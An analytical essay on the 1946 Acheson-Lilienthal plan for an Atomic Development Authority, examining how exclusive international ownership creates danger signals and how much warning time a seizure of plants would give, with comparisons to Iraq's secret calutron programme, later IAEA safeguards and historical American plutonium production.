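# Danger signals and warning time in the 1946 plan for an Atomic Development Authority

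## The 1946 report and what it required of a control plan

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), commonly called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, proposed a new international body, the Atomic Development Authority (the Authority). Barnard, Oppenheimer and three other consultants to the US State Department finished the report on 16 March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Only the Authority would mine uranium, run the plants that make bomb material and study atomic explosives. Nations would keep most other work in the field, some of it under licence. The plan never came into force.

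In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that the bomb gave mankind unprecedented destructive power, that no adequate military defence against it existed, and that no single country could keep it to itself. The United Nations was about to set up an Atomic Energy Commission to look for controls, and the American delegate would need a proposal. Secretary of State James Byrnes therefore appointed a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, his under secretary. Its other members were the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the lawyer John McCloy and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb.

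Acheson's committee passed the work to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was the board's physics expert, and the members followed his lead on the central idea, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The other three were company executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. The five members worked almost full time for seven weeks and toured the plants. At first they expected only to list the options with their drawbacks, but by the end they all agreed on one plan.

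Byrnes released the text on 28 March as a basis for public discussion and expressly not as American policy. The board itself called it "a place to begin". Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose as negotiator, changed parts of it before he presented a plan to the United Nations that June. The board had left out some of the facts behind its conclusions to preserve secrecy, so readers in 1946 had to take part of the technical case on trust.

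### How uranium becomes bomb material

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus can split. This process, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which may split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ slightly in mass. More than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. Uranium-235, which can sustain it, makes up only 0.7 per cent.

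One route to a bomb is to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so engineers have to use their small difference in mass to separate them (Fehner and Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*, 2012). A gaseous diffusion plant does this by passing a gaseous uranium compound through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules get through slightly more easily. The Manhattan Project built such a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, alongside others that used different methods.

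The other route uses a reactor, which physicists at the time called a pile. Inside it, some of the plentiful uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and decays into plutonium. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract it from the uranium, and it splits even more readily than uranium-235. Three reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for the Manhattan Project, whose July 1945 test device used about 13½ pounds (6 kilograms) of it. Uranium-235 and plutonium are the two main fissile materials, meaning materials that can serve as an atomic explosive.

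Producing atomic energy therefore starts with uranium. Thorium cannot keep a chain reaction going, but a reactor that starts on uranium can convert thorium into another explosive, so the board wanted thorium under control too. Barnard and colleagues took great comfort from this dependence on uranium. They wrote that protection against misuse would have been vastly harder if atomic energy could be obtained from clay or iron. They also believed that rich ores occurred only under special geological conditions, which would limit the area that anyone had to watch. Prospectors later weakened that second belief by finding uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946.

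### The case against inspection alone

The popular proposal in 1945 was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check that nobody was making one. The board started with the same proposal but unanimously abandoned it.

The first difficulty was that peaceful and military work share most of their steps and use the same mines, separation plants and reactors. Under a simple ban, a government could lawfully own all of these, and its neighbours would have only its word for where the product went. Since the machinery itself would be permitted, an inspector would have to judge what its owners intended to do with the output, as Wu (1972) observed in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US House of Representatives.

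After consulting a technical committee of the Manhattan Project, the board concluded that no single checkpoint was reliable enough, so every stage on every path from ore to weapon needed some control. The inspectors would have to understand the plants as well as their operators did. A pure police force would soon fall behind in a field that changed so fast, and it could not search sensibly for a factory that worked on a principle its inspectors had never heard of.

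Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant in national hands would need 300 inspectors to offer any real hope of catching diversion, the secret removal of material for weapons. They gave neither a source nor a calculation for the figure. The number is small compared with the 130,000 people the Manhattan Project employed at its peak, but the board was troubled by the work the inspectors would have to do. They would have to check people as well as meters and accounts, question staff of any rank, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The board expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would, and doubted that able scientists would take up such dreary work.

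Rivalry between nations was the objection that the board called the heart of the matter. If nations may run plants that are a short step from bomb-making, each has reason to suspect the others, and that suspicion is a motive to start a secret programme. On this view, a ban policed by inspectors would cause the cheating it was meant to catch. This forecast about governments is the part of the case most open to dispute, whereas any technically competent reader could confirm the overlap between peaceful and military plants.

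The board called inspection a vital component of any system and wanted to make the task small enough for inspectors to manage. Conant and Groves still thought the draft understated the need for it. Lilienthal readily agreed to changes, but in Wu's judgement the tone of the final text remained negative about inspection.

### Six criteria for an adequate plan

Having rejected the obvious scheme, the board set out what any adequate one would have to do. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* the criteria run, in substance, as follows:

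1. The plan must reduce the enforcement of a policy against atomic warfare to a manageable task.
2. It must provide unambiguous and reliable danger signals, early enough for other nations to act on them.
3. It must give security if it works, and leave a nation such as the United States relatively secure if it fails.
4. It must promote the useful side of atomic energy and not merely suppress and police.
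5. It must be flexible enough to cope with new dangers as the field develops.
6. It must rest on international action and keep national rivalry in the dangerous activities to a minimum.

The second criterion requires danger signals to appear when a nation takes steps that "do or may indicate" the beginning of atomic warfare. The word "may" sets a low threshold. An observable act is a danger signal if it shows by itself that a state may be moving towards a weapon, without proof of the state's motive or of a decision to build one. The signal must also leave other nations time to take "appropriate action", alone or in concert, so the criterion does not depend on the United Nations agreeing on a response. The board did not specify what action would be appropriate.

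The earlier a danger signal comes, the less clear it tends to be. The final steps towards a bomb, such as shaping plutonium into a weapon, are hard to mistake for anything else, but they leave little time to respond. The first steps come years earlier and look innocent. A new uranium mine might be meant for power stations, medicine or bombs, and a government that wants to avoid a confrontation can always assume the purpose is peaceful. To satisfy the second criterion, a plan has to turn some early, ordinary-looking act into a danger signal, which it would not be by itself.

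The board's third criterion was how secure a country would be, compared with any other, if the plan or the whole international order collapsed. By that test, the United States would do well while the plan was coming into force. It would not immediately lose its bombs, plants and experience, and nothing in the plan obliged it to stop making bombs at the outset. Early on, it would mainly give up information. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival, capable of building a bomb within five years, as much as a year.

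But the American monopoly was going to end anyway, though nobody knew when. Wu records that Bush and Conant had estimated the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb, while Groves thought twenty more likely. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949.

The third criterion would have to change meaning once the Authority was fully operating, because countries cannot all be better placed than one another. The plan could offer them all at most rough equality after a breakdown. The board meant to secure this through a "strategic balance", distributing plants and stocks so that no country would be ahead if it seized those on its own soil.

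### What the Authority would run and what nations would keep

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board sought to separate dangerous atomic activities from safe ones. An international monopoly of all atomic activities would have been the simplest rule to state, but the board feared that it would cause resentment, disrupt industry and in time lose the support on which security depended. An activity counts as dangerous if the installation, as it stands or after subtle alteration, helps to solve any one of the three main problems of bomb-making: getting the raw material, producing fissile material of the right quality and quantity, and turning that material into a weapon. A uranium mine is therefore dangerous, even though a mine alone is far from enough to make a bomb.

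By that test the board reserved four kinds of work to the Authority:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium;
- enriching uranium-235 by any method then known;
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it;
- research and development on atomic explosives.

The board's reason for the last item was that an Authority ignorant of new weapon designs would not be able to tell which activities had become dangerous.

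Nations and private firms would keep the rest, though the Authority could work in these fields too. The clearest case was the use of radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry. Next came small research reactors, whose fuel and output were too small to matter for weapons. The board was less sure about power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, but counted them as safe if they ran on denatured fuel, contained no uranium or thorium that could breed more fissile material, and had at least minimal supervision.

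Denaturing a fissile material means mixing in another isotope of the same element, which makes the material unfit for an effective bomb until someone removes the added isotope. Chemical methods cannot separate the two. In a statement that the State Department (1946) issued that April, twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, said that building and using the plants to remove the added isotope would probably take one to three years. They warned that a control system based solely on denaturing would not be safe.

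Much of what the plan left to nations depended on denaturing. Baruch soon told the United Nations that the public seemed to have overestimated the technique, and a quarter of a century later Wu still described the principle as undemonstrated in practice. If denaturing fails, the reactors left to nations come closer to what the board itself classed as dangerous. These reactors would also depend on the dangerous plants, the only ones that could make their fuel. The board calculated that the Authority would have to generate about one kilowatt itself for every kilowatt in national hands.

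Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that the line was not sharp. They wrote that it would not stay fixed, and that an agency unable to keep re-examining it would not deserve confidence. They left open whether the member states, a body such as the Security Council, or the Authority's own administrators should have the power to move it.

### Signal and time

The plan's promise of security rests on two claims. The first is that if only the Authority may lawfully carry out dangerous activities (the ownership rule), any national mine or separation plant is a danger signal, because it is a violation whatever its owner intends. The second is that other countries would have time to respond. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board estimated that a country that seized the Authority's plants on its territory would need a year or more to produce enough atomic weapons to have an important influence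 on a war.

Either claim could be true without the other. A seizure might be unmistakable and still give other countries only a few weeks' warning, while a hidden mine might be years away from yielding a bomb and go unnoticed for most of that time. The claims also differ in scope, since the ownership rule applies to every forbidden activity, including one that a state starts from nothing and in secret, while the estimate of a year applies only to seizure, an open act by a country that already has working plants within its borders. Warning time is the interval between when others notice a danger signal and when the violator has the capability they fear. It depends on how early the signal reaches them and how much work the violator still has to do.

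## How exclusive ownership makes an activity a danger signal

If any nation may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, a government's neighbours learn little when it opens a mine. To learn more, they would have to follow the uranium through refineries, reactors and chemical plants and catch someone diverting it. If only the Authority may mine uranium, the government's mine is itself a violation. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls such a mine a "red light", even without evidence that anyone would misuse the ore.

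### From purpose to operation

The board treated plutonium piles the same way. If only the Authority may build and run piles, any other pile is illegal, whatever its owner says it is for.

When peaceful and military programmes share a step, an agreement can either require inspectors to establish the owner's purpose, which nobody can observe directly, or reserve the step for the Authority. If the step is reserved, inspectors need to establish only that a plant exists and that someone other than the Authority is running it. The board wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that it is "not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

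A violation also comes earlier under the ownership rule, when a government starts to dig or build, than under a simple ban on bombs, when it diverts material. For reactors, the board went further and counted "any move in that direction" as illegal. That wording gives more warning time but makes the signal somewhat less clear, because an order for very pure graphite, which some reactors use, might have an innocent explanation, while a half-built reactor is hard to explain away.

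Interference with one of the Authority's own plants is a signal of the same kind, and the board could think of no clearer one. The Authority's staff would be there to report it, so other countries would not have to detect it themselves. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board wrote that signals should be "clear, simple, and vivid" because of their effect on public opinion. A government would find it much easier to rouse voters over a neighbour expelling the Authority from a reactor than over a discrepancy in plutonium accounts.

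The board overstated its case when it described a national mine as an unambiguous signal of warlike purposes, because the rule against such mines makes only their illegality unambiguous. A government might open a mine for revenue or prestige, or because it does not trust the Authority to supply it fairly. Neighbours can infer a military purpose with more confidence if honest governments can get what they need lawfully. The board provided for this by having the Authority sell uranium for its few commercial uses and lease denatured fuel for national reactors. If the Authority supplied these late or unfairly, governments would have innocent reasons to break the rule, and neighbours could infer less from a violation, although it would still meet the board's low threshold for a danger signal.

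### Why fewer alarms would be false

An example with illustrative numbers shows the benefit of the rule. Suppose nations lawfully run 100 separation plants and one of them diverts material for bombs. Inspectors raise an alarm at 90 per cent of plants that divert material and, by mistake, at 5 per cent of those that do not. On average they will raise 0.9 true alarms (90 per cent of 1) and 4.95 false ones (5 per cent of 99), so only about 15 per cent of alarms are true (0.9 out of 5.85). A government that hears an alarm should still think the plant is probably not diverting material, which gives it a respectable reason to wait if it would rather avoid a confrontation.

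Better inspection helps, but with so many honest plants, inspectors would have to flag very few of them by mistake. If they wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of honest plants, just under half of their alarms would be true. For nine alarms in ten to be true, they could wrongly flag only about one honest plant in a thousand.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began checking civilian nuclear programmes for diversion long after the 1946 plan failed, has had to plan for false alarms. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) describes how the agency's technical advisers tried in the 1970s to quantify the aims of inspection. They chose four quantities, including the probability of a false alarm.

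Under the ownership rule, the 99 honest plants do not exist as national plants, because the Authority runs whatever separation plants the world needs. Inspectors who confirm that a national separation plant exists have therefore confirmed a violation. They may still struggle to confirm it, since a separation plant can resemble other heavy industry from the air and a country has many more ordinary factories than separation plants. But a thorough visit can usually establish what a building contains, whereas it may never establish what the owner intends.

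Getting inside a suspicious factory might take the Authority some time. It would have access to regions it was surveying for uranium and to reactors using its fuel, but not automatically to every such factory. The board suggested that the Authority could present a body such as the International Court with a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to justify a closer look. If satisfied, the court might ask the government concerned to admit the Authority's staff. The board acknowledged that this raised many unanswered questions, and an obvious one is what would happen if the government refused.

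The Authority would also have to prevent theft from its own plants, where missing material would still be hard to spot. The board saw an advantage in having the same organisation design, run and police the plants. The Authority could choose layouts, accounting systems and even separation methods that made diversion easy to notice, and could leave a uranium deposit unmined if its output would be too hard to audit.

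The rule does not directly change the chance of finding a hidden plant. Suppose, again for illustration, that a government builds a plant in secret and that outsiders have a 30 per cent chance of finding it in time. Declaring the plant illegal does not raise that chance, so in the other 70 per cent of cases there is still no signal. But when outsiders do find the plant, they need not argue about what it is for.

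The rule might indirectly improve those odds. The Authority's geologists would know the world's uranium deposits better than any government, and its engineers would work in many countries. The board wanted them to stay informed about electricity supplies in particular, because separation plants used a great deal of power.

Having no lawful national plants would also help. Cochran argued that a declared enrichment plant gives a government cover for buying the parts of a secret one. It can also supply a secret plant with partly enriched uranium. By his calculation, starting from ordinary reactor fuel instead of natural uranium can cut the remaining enrichment work by more than 80 per cent, so the secret plant can be much smaller.

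### Could a country hide the whole effort?

The board concluded that a secret programme running all the way from mine to bomb "should be impossible to hide", because it would be vast and involve many separate and difficult undertakings, several of them hard to disguise. The board made this claim only about programmes large enough to pose a threat or to tempt a government to cheat, but it accepted that camouflage or a remote site could make a particular illegal operation much harder to find, and that nobody would tolerate a thorough inspection of a nation's entire industry.

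Much depended on this conclusion, because the board planned no systematic, large-scale inspection of anything except raw materials. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan*, a set of lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101, it relied on two beliefs of the time: that uranium was extremely scarce, which would make mining easy to control, and that nobody could in practice conceal an enrichment plant. The board itself was more cautious about enrichment. It thought separation plants would quite probably always be huge and need a great deal of power, but added that this was "not a law of nature".

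Iraq severely tested the claim in the 1980s. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection. Davis and Kay, who both took part in the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the secret effort employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost perhaps $5–10 billion. Its workforce was about a fifth the size of the Manhattan Project's at its peak.

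Iraq's main method was the calutron, a machine the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge. It fires a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two isotopes land in different places. Iraqi engineers built several generations of prototypes at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited twice a year. The inspectors went only to the facilities Iraq had declared, which took up little more than a quarter of the site.

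The production plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Its main building measured about 80 by 120 metres, and the site had a 175-megawatt substation. Analysts noticed it during the war but thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. American aircraft first hit it almost by chance, and planners realised that it mattered only when they saw hundreds of people hurrying equipment out of the building.

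Even on the ground, the first inspectors could not tell what Tarmiya was for. Thorne (1992) recounts in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that Iraq had declared it made transformers there, but the inspectors saw that the site's enormous electricity supply did not fit that claim. A defector then described a huge calutron project, and reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs. Veterans of the American calutron programme studied the inspectors' pictures of the buildings. The second inspection team chased the discs, which were magnets, and photographed them on a convoy of nearly a hundred vehicles.

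This history is strong evidence against the claim "impossible to hide". A programme of 27,000 people had reached industrial scale, and it took a war, a defector and inspectors with exceptional powers to expose it. Defenders of the board could reply that Iraq had not finished. Only 8 of the 70 machines planned for the main building were working when the bombing began, and Davis and Kay thought Iraq was still 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The plant was also designed to produce only enough material for one or two bombs a year, which the board might not have considered a threat on the scale it had in mind, though it would still have worried Iraq's neighbours.

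The board was right that an effort of this size leaves visible traces. Investigators saw Iraq's building and later its power supply, but at first nobody recognised what they were for. Davis and Kay blamed an assumption, shared by governments, the IAEA and independent experts, that no country would bother with such an old and inefficient method. The people who helped to identify the plant had worked on similar machines, which supports the board's view that inspectors should also be builders. However, an Authority might not have kept experts on an abandoned technology for 45 years.

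Iraq's uranium supply is a harder case for the plan, because the board wanted the tightest control over raw materials. Thorne reports that Iraq had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never declared to the IAEA. Some came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, whose mines the Authority would have controlled under the 1946 plan. But Iraq had extracted some of it at home as a by-product of making phosphate fertiliser. A fertiliser plant is lawful, so inspectors would again have to look for misuse inside a legitimate business.

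Centrifuge plants are even smaller and harder to detect. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules gather at the wall, and a plant passes the gas through many centrifuges in turn. Cochran quotes estimates by Marvin Miller, who studied the weapons risks of these plants, that one producing 25 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium a year would probably need less than 100 kilowatts of power and about 500 square metres of floor. That output is within the range of 15 to 30 kilograms a year for which Iraq designed Tarmiya.

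| | Tarmiya, as designed | Centrifuge plant in Miller's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium per year | 15–30 kg | 25 kg |
| Floor area | about 9,600 m² (main building only) | about 500 m² |
| Electricity | 175 MW (substation capacity) | under 0.1 MW |

Monitoring electricity supplies, one of the board's main ideas for detecting a secret separation plant, would be almost useless against a centrifuge plant, which uses so little power. Air sampling would not help much either. The gas inside the plant is at very low pressure, so a leak mostly lets air in and releases hardly any uranium.

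A secret centrifuge programme would still need uranium, specialised parts and people who knew how to use them. Iraq's centrifuges resembled those of URENCO, a European enrichment consortium, and Iraq easily bought controlled materials and machine tools from Western suppliers. If the Authority had owned all enrichment from the start, fewer companies would have sold such equipment and fewer engineers would have known the designs. The ownership rule might therefore have slowed the spread of the technology, but it would have done little to expose centrifuges in a country that could already build its own.

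In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp reverses the 1946 argument. He argues that if countries can make weapons secretly with their own technology, institutions focused on controlling technology will be inadequate, and policy may have to return to why governments want the bomb. The board had turned from motives to operations because operations were easier to see. Centrifuges have removed much of that advantage, but only for plants that nobody has found. A centrifuge hall that inspectors have entered would violate the ownership rule as plainly as a gaseous diffusion plant.

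### Where the line blurs

The signal is also only as clear as the boundary between what nations may and may not do, and that boundary was less sharp for activities near the middle of the range. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, for example, called power reactors "more marginal" than research reactors.

The board wanted the Authority to check each reactor's design, and perhaps inspect its construction, to stop operators from secretly adding uranium or thorium. A safe reactor would have no space for these materials, and builders might have to use iron or lead parts that nobody could remove. The Authority's engineers would then visit often, officially to give technical advice. The board expected them to learn more this way than ordinary inspectors would.

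The false-alarm problem returns for these reactors because they are lawful. Their existence is not a danger signal, so visitors have to look for misuse. The board accepted this weaker signal because diverting the fuel would take several conspicuous steps. The operator would have to shut down the reactor, clean the radioactive waste products out of the fuel, remove the denaturant and set up a weapons plant.

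New discoveries could also change which activities counted as dangerous. The board asked how the Authority might take back an activity it had left to nations if it turned out to be dangerous, but offered no procedure. When such a change took effect, even honest operators would be running forbidden plants, and the plants would not be a sign of bad intentions until there had been time to close them or hand them over. A government planning to cheat could use this transition period to stall.

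### National enrichment under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT left nuclear plants under national control. A member without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes if it accepts IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection. A declared enrichment plant therefore does not show whether its owner wants a bomb.

Governments were still arguing about the extent of this right in December 2026, during a war between the United States and Iran. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told a conference in Doha that treaty members could enrich up to "three point something percent". Iran's mission in Vienna replied that the treaty set no limit for peaceful purposes, and mentioned enrichment above 20 per cent for ship propulsion. Iran was right about the text of the treaty, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iran refutes UN chief's claim that NPT caps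 enrichment* (2026). Guterres may have been thinking of a cap in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. The United States was pressing Iran to give up enrichment altogether. The ownership rule would have prevented the argument over percentages, because any national enrichment would have been a violation.

The treaty does make it a clear offence to hide nuclear material from the IAEA. Cochran points out that a breach of safeguards is also a breach of the treaty, so inspectors who find undeclared uranium need not prove it was meant for a bomb. But the offence is hiding the material, not enriching it, and a government caught with a secret plant can say it merely failed to report a peaceful one.

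Iraq took roughly that position in July 1991. It admitted to three methods of uranium enrichment but said it had complied with the treaty, and through the summer it denied any intention of making weapons. In September, inspectors found bomb-design papers in Baghdad that showed otherwise, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for days. Iraq acknowledged weapons research in October. Under the ownership rule, the calutrons alone would have been a sufficient danger signal in July.

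Inspection of lawful plants has improved since then. In the mid-1990s the IAEA introduced particle sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces near the machines and analyse the uranium particles they pick up. Miller credited the method with dramatically improving the agency's ability to catch a declared plant secretly making highly enriched uranium. Because the test is precise and particles are hard to contain, the false-alarm rate for this kind of cheating could be far below the 5 per cent in the example above. But as of 2005 the IAEA could not tell whether a plant was making more low-enriched uranium than it declared, and that surplus could feed a hidden plant.

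Cochran concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not have enrichment plants, even under safeguards. An enrichment plant in any of those states would then be a clear danger signal, as the board wanted in 1946. States that already had nuclear weapons would keep their plants, whereas the board had intended the Authority to take over those too.

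## How long a seizure would take to yield weapons that mattered

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board estimated that a country would need "a year or more" after a seizure to make enough atomic weapons to have "an important influence on the outcome of war". The country could make a first bomb much sooner, but the board did not estimate when. It also did not say how many weapons would have an important influence, so anyone testing the estimate has to supply a number.

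*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* separately estimates that if an operator diverted the denatured fuel from one of the power reactors that nations would run under licence, turning it into a small number of weapons would take about two or three years. That is longer than a country would need to build an arsenal after seizing one of the Authority's plutonium plants, because the seized plant would be a working source of bomb material, whereas the reactor operator would have a limited load of fuel and would first have to build a plant to remove the denaturant. The board expected that plant to be smaller than Oak Ridge or Hanford but still to require a large effort and considerable engineering skill.

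The board also warned that new methods might one day make denatured material usable in bombs without removing the denaturant. Within two weeks of publication, others had raised so many questions that Groves convened the scientists who issued the April statement on denaturing.

### The conditions behind the year

The board expected a long delay only under certain conditions:

- The Authority keeps its stocks of bomb material as small as economics and engineering allow.
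- As far as practicable, it denatures those stocks or keeps them at concentrations too low for bombs.
- It designs its plants to be as hard to misuse as possible.
- It spreads plants and stocks among countries, so that no host has more than a share.

The estimate also holds only for a country with no finished bombs of its own, so it could not apply to the United States until the Americans had given theirs up.

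A simple formula shows how these conditions affect the delay:

T = c + max(0, (N·m − S) / P)

T is the number of months from the seizure to an arsenal of N weapons. Each weapon takes m kilograms of fissile material, so the arsenal needs N·m kilograms. The country seizes S kilograms of usable stock and can make P kilograms more each month. The production time still needed is the shortfall, N·m − S, divided by P, or zero if the stock already covers everything. T is that production time plus c, the time it takes to turn the last batch of material into finished weapons.

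Suppose, for illustration, that 20 weapons would matter, that each takes 6 kilograms of plutonium, that the seized plants make 10 kilograms a month and that conversion takes one month. A country that seized the plants but no usable material would need 12 months to produce the required 120 kilograms and one month to convert the last of it, or 13 months in all, though its first bomb would be ready in about seven weeks. Seizing 60 kilograms of usable material as well would cut the total to 7 months, and seizing 120 kilograms would cut it to 1 month.

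The number of weapons assumed to be enough, N, matters as much as the stock. If N is 10, the 13 months fall to 7, and if N is 40, they rise to 25.

The formula assumes that the plants run at full output from the first day. But the Authority's foreign staff might leave or disable the machinery, and other countries could stop sending uranium. Even the United States still relied on a single mine in the Belgian Congo as its principal source of ore in 1947, according to *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission. A country without a mine would have only the uranium already in its reactors and refineries.

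### What counts as usable stock

The board pointed out that the Authority would have to build up appreciable quantities of denatured material before any nation could run a safe power reactor. The one-year estimate therefore depends heavily on that material being useless to whoever seizes it.

For uranium, denaturing would do little to stop a country that had also seized an enrichment plant. The obvious way to denature uranium-235 is to dilute it with uranium-238, and enrichment plants separate those two isotopes. The country could feed the denatured stock into the plant. Because the stock would already be partly enriched, like the reactor fuel fed to a secret plant in Cochran's example, this would take much less work than starting from natural uranium.

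The Authority would have had no plant for separating the isotopes of plutonium, but a bomb-maker might not have needed one. In a memorandum of 30 July 1945, reproduced in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945* (Dannen 2015), Groves mentioned an undesirable isotope that became more plentiful as Hanford raised its production rate. This isotope, plutonium-240, could set a bomb off too early and weaken the blast, but Groves still expected an explosion equivalent to thousands of tons of TNT. Plutonium-240 was also the natural choice for denaturing plutonium. Denatured plutonium would have contained much more of it than Hanford's did, so the memorandum does not prove that denatured plutonium would work in a bomb. It does suggest that the isotope would weaken a bomb well before it made one impossible.

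### American production from 1945 to 1948

The Manhattan Project's production rates were among its most closely guarded secrets, because they reveal how many bombs a country can make. The historian Wellerstein (2025) reconstructed them from declassified documents in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*. He took the plutonium figures from a barely legible microfilm graph by counting pixels, so they are approximate, but they agree fairly well with separate records of shipments from Hanford.

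Hanford produced its first plutonium in January 1945 and had made about 122 kilograms by the end of January 1946, enough for about 20 bombs of the Nagasaki type at 6.2 kilograms each. That took close to the 13 months in the example, but engineers were still starting up the plant for part of that time and made less than 2 kilograms in the first four months. A country that seized a running plant would skip this stage. Hanford made the other 120 kilograms in nine months. From the end of September 1945, when output was near its peak of about 20 kilograms a month, making 120 kilograms took only about seven months.

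Output then fell. The graphite in the reactors was swelling, which threatened to put them out of use. In the spring of 1946 the operators put one of the three reactors on stand-by so that they would not all wear out together, according to the Manhattan District (1946), the army organisation that ran the project. By early 1947 Hanford was shipping about 9 kilograms a month, and at that rate 120 kilograms would take more than 13 months. An estimate based on Hanford could therefore be seven months or more than a year, depending on which rate is used. A government that had seized the reactors to win a war would probably run them hard and accept the damage.

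Groves's memorandum suggests an even shorter time. He forecast three or four bombs in September 1945, the same number in October, at least five in November and seven in December, for a total of 18 to 20 in four months from plants that were already running. The war ended before anyone had to meet this schedule. By Wellerstein's figures, Hanford made about 69 kilograms of plutonium in those months, enough for 11 bombs, so uranium from Oak Ridge would have had to supply the rest. But Groves could draw on the entire American complex, while a single host country under the 1946 plan would have had only part of such a system.

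The American stock also shows why the board wanted the Authority to hold so little usable material. When the board finished its report in March 1946, Hanford had made roughly 150 kilograms of plutonium, of which the explosions of 1945 had used about 12. The rest would have been enough for about 22 bombs. A country that seized that much usable material would not have to make any more, and its neighbours would have to respond in the time it took to convert the material into weapons.

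The number of bombs the United States had suggests the opposite. According to figures released by the Department of Energy (1993), the stockpile held 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Hanford had made about 269 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 1946. The amount left after the wartime explosions and two tests in 1946 was enough for about 39 bombs, more than four times as many as existed.

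Hewlett and Duncan describe shortages of other parts that were holding up production: initiators, which release neutrons at the right instant to start the chain reaction, and the shaped explosive charges that compress the plutonium. A navy plant in California cast acceptable charges only after months of failure, and officials did not expect its new facilities to start production before April 1948. The size of the stockpile shocked President Truman when he learned of it in April 1947.

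This experience gives the board's estimate some support. A country could seize plenty of plutonium and still be unable to make weapons quickly, in which case one month would be far too short an estimate of the conversion time. Under the plan, it would also have had no lawful programme of its own for developing atomic explosives. But the American shortages came after the wartime organisation had run down, and Groves had expected that organisation to deliver seven bombs in one month. A government planning a seizure could prepare many of the non-nuclear parts beforehand, since work on shaped explosives can pass for ordinary weapons research. Initiators would be harder to prepare, because the American design used polonium, a short-lived element that Hanford's reactors also produced.

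### Where the figure came from

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives no calculation for the one-year estimate, and a search of other accounts of the board's work found none. If one survives, it is most likely in Lilienthal's journals or the official history's account of how the board drafted its report.

The board knew enough to calculate how long a seizure would take to yield weapons that mattered. Barnard and colleagues wrote that they had unlimited access to the facts they needed. Oppenheimer knew how much material a bomb required, and Thomas's company, Monsanto, was responsible for making initiators. Any calculation based on actual production rates would have had to stay secret in 1946.

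The one-year figure may equally have been a rounded judgement. It is reasonable for a country that seized plants of about Hanford's size but little usable stock. Such a country would not have to build reactors, which American officials in 1947 estimated would take two years or more, but it would still have to accumulate material and make weapons. The example's 13-month result is not evidence that the board reasoned this way, because the choice of 20 weapons was arbitrary.

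### Why the year became shorter

Later developments changed every number in the formula except the conversion time, and each change shortened the warning time. The table assumes that the country seizes no usable stock and that conversion takes one month.

| Case | Weapons needed (N) | Plutonium per weapon (m) | Monthly output (P) | Time to arsenal (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 6 kg | 10 kg | 13 months |
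| Less plutonium per weapon | 20 | 2.5 kg | 10 kg | 6 months |
| Larger plants | 20 | 6 kg | 100 kg | 2.2 months |
| Fewer weapons needed | 3 | 6 kg | 10 kg | 2.8 months |
| All three changes | 3 | 2.5 kg | 100 kg | 1.1 months |

Bomb designers were already working on ways to use less plutonium when the board met. The most direct was a composite core, which combines plutonium with enriched uranium. Wellerstein cites an estimate that the composite cores tested in 1948 contained about 2 to 2.5 kilograms of plutonium and a similar amount of uranium. Oak Ridge was making about 70 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a month by the spring of 1946, so plutonium was the scarcer ingredient. A country would have needed both materials to make a composite core, and the Authority could have made it harder to get both by keeping reactors and enrichment plants in different countries.

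The plants also grew. Hanford had made about 0.3 tonnes of plutonium by April 1947, and Westinghouse Hanford's *Plutonium and tritium produced in the Hanford Site production reactors* gives its lifetime total as 67.4 tonnes. That total averages more than 100 kilograms a month over the roughly four decades the reactors ran, though about a fifth of the plutonium was not weapons-grade.

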